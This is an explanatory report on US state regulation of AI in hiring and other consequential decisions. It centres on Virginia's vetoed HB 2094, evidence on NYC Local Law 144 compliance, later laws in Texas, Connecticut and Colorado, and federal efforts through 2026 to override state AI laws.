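Both groups cited New York City's Local Law 144, which has governed automated hiring tools since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor check these tools for sex and race bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

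Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how often job seekers could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found few documents, even among the employers that were advertising jobs in the city:

| Employers | Number | Bias audits found | Notices found |
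|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising New York City jobs | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The law leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them. Of the 26 companies that replied to the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had kept its automated tools but stopped using them for jobs in New York.

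These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent notices only after a person applied, but the students never applied. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations. Consumer Reports accurately described the finding as low "affirmative compliance". EPIC wrote of companies' "noncompliance", which the study did not establish. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

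A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It found 116 published bias audits by November 2024, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Virginia's test would have left companies even more room to avoid coverage than New York's. New York's law covers a score that counts for more than any other single criterion, even if a person also considers the file. In Virginia, meaningful human consideration would have taken the same score outside the law. The comparison therefore supports the consumer groups' main argument, that companies could exclude themselves from the law.

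New York City's experience is weaker evidence of how Virginia's law would have worked overall. New York's law depends on complaints and gives the city no power to investigate proactively, according to Wright and colleagues, while Virginia's attorney general could have demanded documents on reasonable suspicion. The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it ineffective, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Some of the missing audits may therefore be due to poor enforcement rather than the definition.

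### Whether a narrow law was better than none

The bill's supporters answered that only a narrow bill had a chance of passing. "No bill is perfect," wrote Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition. The close vote supports their argument, since Maldonado would have lost her majority if a single senator had defected, and more than one might have opposed a ban on discriminatory systems. She also told colleagues that she was open to changes. The law would not have taken effect until July 2026, so legislators would have had the whole 2026 session to fix it. In the meantime, companies that accepted they were covered would have begun preparing assessments and records that no other Virginia law clearly required.

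But Youngkin vetoed even the narrowed bill. Legislators can also use a delay to weaken a law. In Colorado, a state task force proposed significant revisions before the AI law took effect, and legislators had already proposed alternatives, according to Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*. The state eventually replaced the law without applying it.

National groups also had reason to worry that other states might copy a weak Virginia law. Virginia passed a consumer privacy law in 2021 that industry approved of and consumer advocates considered too soft. By 2025, 19 states had privacy laws, most of which grew out of that framework, Pluribus News reported. Legislators in 16 other states had introduced AI bills similar to Virginia's in 2025, though the bills in five of those states had died or looked dead by the time of the veto. Williams warned states considering AI rules not to "repeat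 Virginia's mistakes". For a national group, blocking a bad model could matter more than a modest gain for Virginians, though a Virginian turned down for an apartment might reasonably disagree.

Later events somewhat favoured Maldonado's side of the argument. Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025, so if Youngkin had signed HB 2094, legislators could have fixed it under a friendlier governor. The victory also gave the consumer groups a chance at the stronger bill they had wanted. But Maldonado planned to return with a narrower bill, limited to health care, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025).

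## What analysts said the veto meant and what followed

Lawyers and reporters began interpreting the veto within days. Most were less interested in Virginia than in what the veto suggested about other states considering similar bills. Those states and a new Democratic government in Virginia have since acted, so it is possible to check the analysts' predictions.

### Forecasts from spring 2025

Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures, wrote after the veto that Republican and Democratic states might go "more drastically separate ways" on AI laws. Until then, these laws had seemed likely to spread through both groups of states, as consumer privacy laws had. The publication also wrote that a Republican version of Colorado's law was unlikely to take hold, and it expected the veto to energize opponents of regulation.

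Levi and Ridgway, two lawyers at Skadden, were more tentative. In *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future of State-Level*, they wrote that the veto "may signal" a growing partisan divide, with state Republicans adopting the Trump administration's stance, especially on rules against bias. They also reported, without endorsing it, critics' largely nonpartisan objection that the documents and assessments required by HB 2094 would create a lot of paperwork but have little practical effect.

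Davis Polk, another law firm, left open whether AI rules would become a partisan issue. It compared Youngkin's reasoning with President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, and quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Youngkin, who used the phrase "as it is taking off", may have been echoing Vance or just using a common expression. Davis Polk also compared Youngkin with Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, who had vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 because he thought regulation had to keep pace with the technology. Newsom's veto does not fit well with a purely partisan explanation, although the bill he vetoed dealt with the most advanced AI models and not with discrimination.

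Steptoe thought the veto might be part of a trend towards state deregulation, and it had good evidence from Colorado. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed that state's AI law in 2024 with "reservations". He disliked its reporting requirements and its focus on a system's results instead of discriminatory intent. He was also open to a federal law that would override state ones. Hengesbaugh (2025), of the law firm Baker McKenzie, likewise saw a "fraught path" for comprehensive state laws, because legislators had not agreed on how to regulate AI.

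The law firm Ogletree Deakins wrote in the National Law Review that companies might want to keep improving their internal AI rules, because bills covering private companies were pending in twenty states and Colorado had already enacted its law. Law firms profit from such advice, but companies operating in several states had reason to prepare.

Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, rejected the idea of a turning point. "I don't think the sands are shifting," he told Pluribus News, adding that industry had tried to create that impression. He blamed the failure of other bills on short legislative sessions and budget crises, and said nobody had expected strong regulation from Republican states such as Texas. Bills he considered strong were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York.

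### Caroli's explanation of the veto

In her CSIS comparison of HB 2094 with the EU's AI Act, Laura Caroli wrote that the "true reason" for Youngkin's veto lay in "the state's Republican majority" and the trend against regulation led by the Trump administration.

Democrats controlled both chambers, as Levi and Ridgway noted, and a Republican majority would probably have stopped HB 2094 before it reached the governor. Party did matter, because Youngkin was a Republican and his party had enough seats to sustain his veto.

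Caroli's second reason is more plausible, given the similarities Davis Polk noticed, but it is hard to prove because Youngkin did not cite federal policy as a reason for the veto.

### What the veto left in force

Ogletree Deakins pointed out that AI was still regulated in Virginia after the veto. Laws on discrimination, consumer protection and data privacy applied to decisions made with software, so an employer whose hiring tool produced biased results could still be liable. But Virginia did not explicitly require private companies to assess such a tool beforehand or adopt the kind of risk program that HB 2094 prescribed.

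State agencies also remained subject to Youngkin's Executive Order 30. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency had published standards under that order in June 2024, and companies selling AI to the state had to meet them. The agency also set up a registry of the AI systems state agencies use, according to the legislature's watchdog, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

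These rules had gaps. In October 2026, JLARC reported that the state was "falling short" in preparing to use AI and to guard against its misuse (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). It found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). That undercuts Youngkin's use of Executive Order 30 as proof of responsible governance, though his successor, who had been in office for nine months, shares the responsibility.

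### Texas, Connecticut and Colorado

Texas changed course before Youngkin's veto, so the veto cannot have caused the change. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill that borrowed from Colorado's law, but he abandoned it earlier in March 2025. His new bill, HB 149, dealt mainly with the state government's own use of AI. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids companies to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove intent. It does not require companies to conduct impact assessments.

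The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, counts Texas among the states with AI laws that affect employment. That is accurate, but the Texas law, a ban on deliberate discrimination, is much less demanding than others on the list.

Connecticut's SB 2 was closer to HB 2094, and it already faced a veto threat when Youngkin acted. The state Senate passed it in May 2025, but the House never voted on it. A year later Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a different bill, SB 5. It requires employers to disclose when software is a substantial factor in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explained that SB 5 requires no risk assessments from employers and does not address algorithmic discrimination. Its employment rules apply only to systems that employers deploy from 1 October 2027. According to Proskauer, SB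 5 still goes further than HB 2094 in protecting existing employees as well as applicants.

Colorado took longer to back away from its AI Act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes failed attempts in 2025 to amend it. Legislators did postpone the act from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued over the law. The legislature replaced it before any court had ruled, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

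DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) noted that Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops the requirement for impact assessments, but it keeps rules on transparency and documentation and gives people certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" a decision about them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, called the original "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

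Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributed Colorado's change to growing worries about overregulation. It cited the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act. Polis's doubts about the Colorado law predated Youngkin's veto. The veto may have encouraged opponents in Colorado, but the state's retreat is easy to explain without it.

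Pluribus News was right that Republicans would not adopt Colorado's model. But Democratic states did not stick with it either, and none of these three states now has the duty of care that HB 2094 would have created. Steptoe's suggestion of a broader retreat has proved more accurate. Scherer could fairly reply that states are still passing AI laws, and that some of the new ones give people useful information, but states have moved away from the approach that Virginia's bill shared with Colorado's law.

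### Virginia under Democratic control

The November 2025 election gave Democrats the governorship and 64 of the 100 House seats. On 14 November, Maldonado told Fisher Phillips (2025), an employment law firm, that her planned health-care version of HB 2094 would still involve impact assessments. She also planned about a dozen technology bills, along with three on chatbots.

Maldonado was cautious even with her party in charge. She said that threats of a federal moratorium on state AI laws had led her to focus first on disclosure and transparency. She also hesitated to let individuals sue, recalling that Democrats had lost full control the last time they had it, after passing a lot of legislation quickly. Too few people knew how to audit AI systems, she said, "so we've got to build that."

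She may never have introduced the health-care version. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a catalogue of the 2026 session, lists two bills by her. HB 635 would have regulated chatbots. HB 668, which failed, concerned AI in mental health services. It is the closest match to her plan, but its title suggests rules for therapists rather than a revival of HB 2094. A similarly titled Senate bill, SB 269, would have let therapists use AI if they took responsibility for it and told their patients.

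On 11 December 2025, a month before the session, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia's allocation from that program was close to $1.5 billion, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

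The whole $1.5 billion was not necessarily at risk. The order applied to "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building broadband networks. Still, the threat worried legislators. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, said an AI bill had to pass three tests:

- It could not conflict with Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act.
- It could not have a significant effect on the state budget.
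- It could not clash with Trump's order.

His committee put off Maldonado's HB 635 until 2027. She had expected the bill to be safe because the order let states regulate child safety, but then the White House warned Republican-led Utah about a child-safety bill.

The House committee also put off Senator Saddam Azlan Salim's SB 586 over the broadband money, after the Senate had passed it by 23 to 16. The bill would have required health insurers to disclose how they use AI on claims, barred them from denying claims on the basis of AI alone, and given patients a faster outside review. HB 2094 had exempted insurers. Salim told VPM News that the worry was not AI itself but a federal government that "does not want us to do anything".

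The broadband threat was one reason, but Hayes also considered many of the bills premature and technically unsound, and said that with state policy "it's not always the greatest thing to be first". The new governor, Abigail Spanberger, did not press for quick action. Her spokesperson said her office was working with sponsors to make sure AI bills supported her goal of making Virginia the top state for business and took account of the risk to broadband funds. Senator Stella Pekarsky, a Democrat who lost an AI bill of her own, objected, "I don't think we can legislate from a position of fear."

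Party lines explain little of this, and a Republican president influenced the outcome more than Republicans in Richmond did. Cardinal News (2026) reported that the Senate passed the therapy bill 39 to 0 and a bill on chatbots and minors 39 to 1, but the Democratic House postponed both.

Hayes did get one AI bill passed, HB 797. It would originally have licensed independent organisations to check AI systems, but the final act only ordered a study of the idea, with a report due by 1 November 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills as of the End of the 2026* (2026). Such organisations could one day supply the auditors Maldonado found lacking, but the act concerns standards for preventing injury and property damage, not discrimination.

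### Plans for 2027

Virginia's leaders became bolder during the autumn. In September, Spanberger issued an executive order creating a "rapid-response" task force on AI (Governor of Virginia, *Executive Order 22 (2026)*, 2026). On 13 October, the day JLARC made its recommendations, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, *Delegate*, 2026). Several legislators from Southwest Virginia also expected action (Dickens, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*, 2026).

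Much of the new agenda concerns chatbots and children. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) reports that legislators have approved priorities for chatbot rules that focus on child safety, parental controls and mental health. In late November, Spanberger and other leading Democrats promised tougher oversight of AI and action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027* (Schmidt and Heckt, 2026) notes that they have more proposals to announce. A bill on hiring or housing decisions therefore remains possible, but it does not appear to be a priority.

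### Federal attempts to override state laws

No federal statute had overridden state AI laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what the administration had tried instead. The White House followed Trump's order with a framework in March 2026 that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law can implicitly override laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. No court has settled the question, and Colorado removed the most obvious test case when it replaced its AI Act.

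Congress has been moving towards a narrower approach. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state obligations on AI developers covering risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, but leave states free to regulate companies that use AI. In November Trahan proposed also keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

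If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a future version of HB 2094 could probably keep the bill's most important parts (the impact assessment, the notice and the appeal), because those were duties of deployers. The requirement that developers give their customers documentation would be more vulnerable, because a court might treat it as a rule on disclosing risks. The threat to Virginia's broadband money would no longer be a reason to wait, so legislators would have to decide whether they still wanted such a law.
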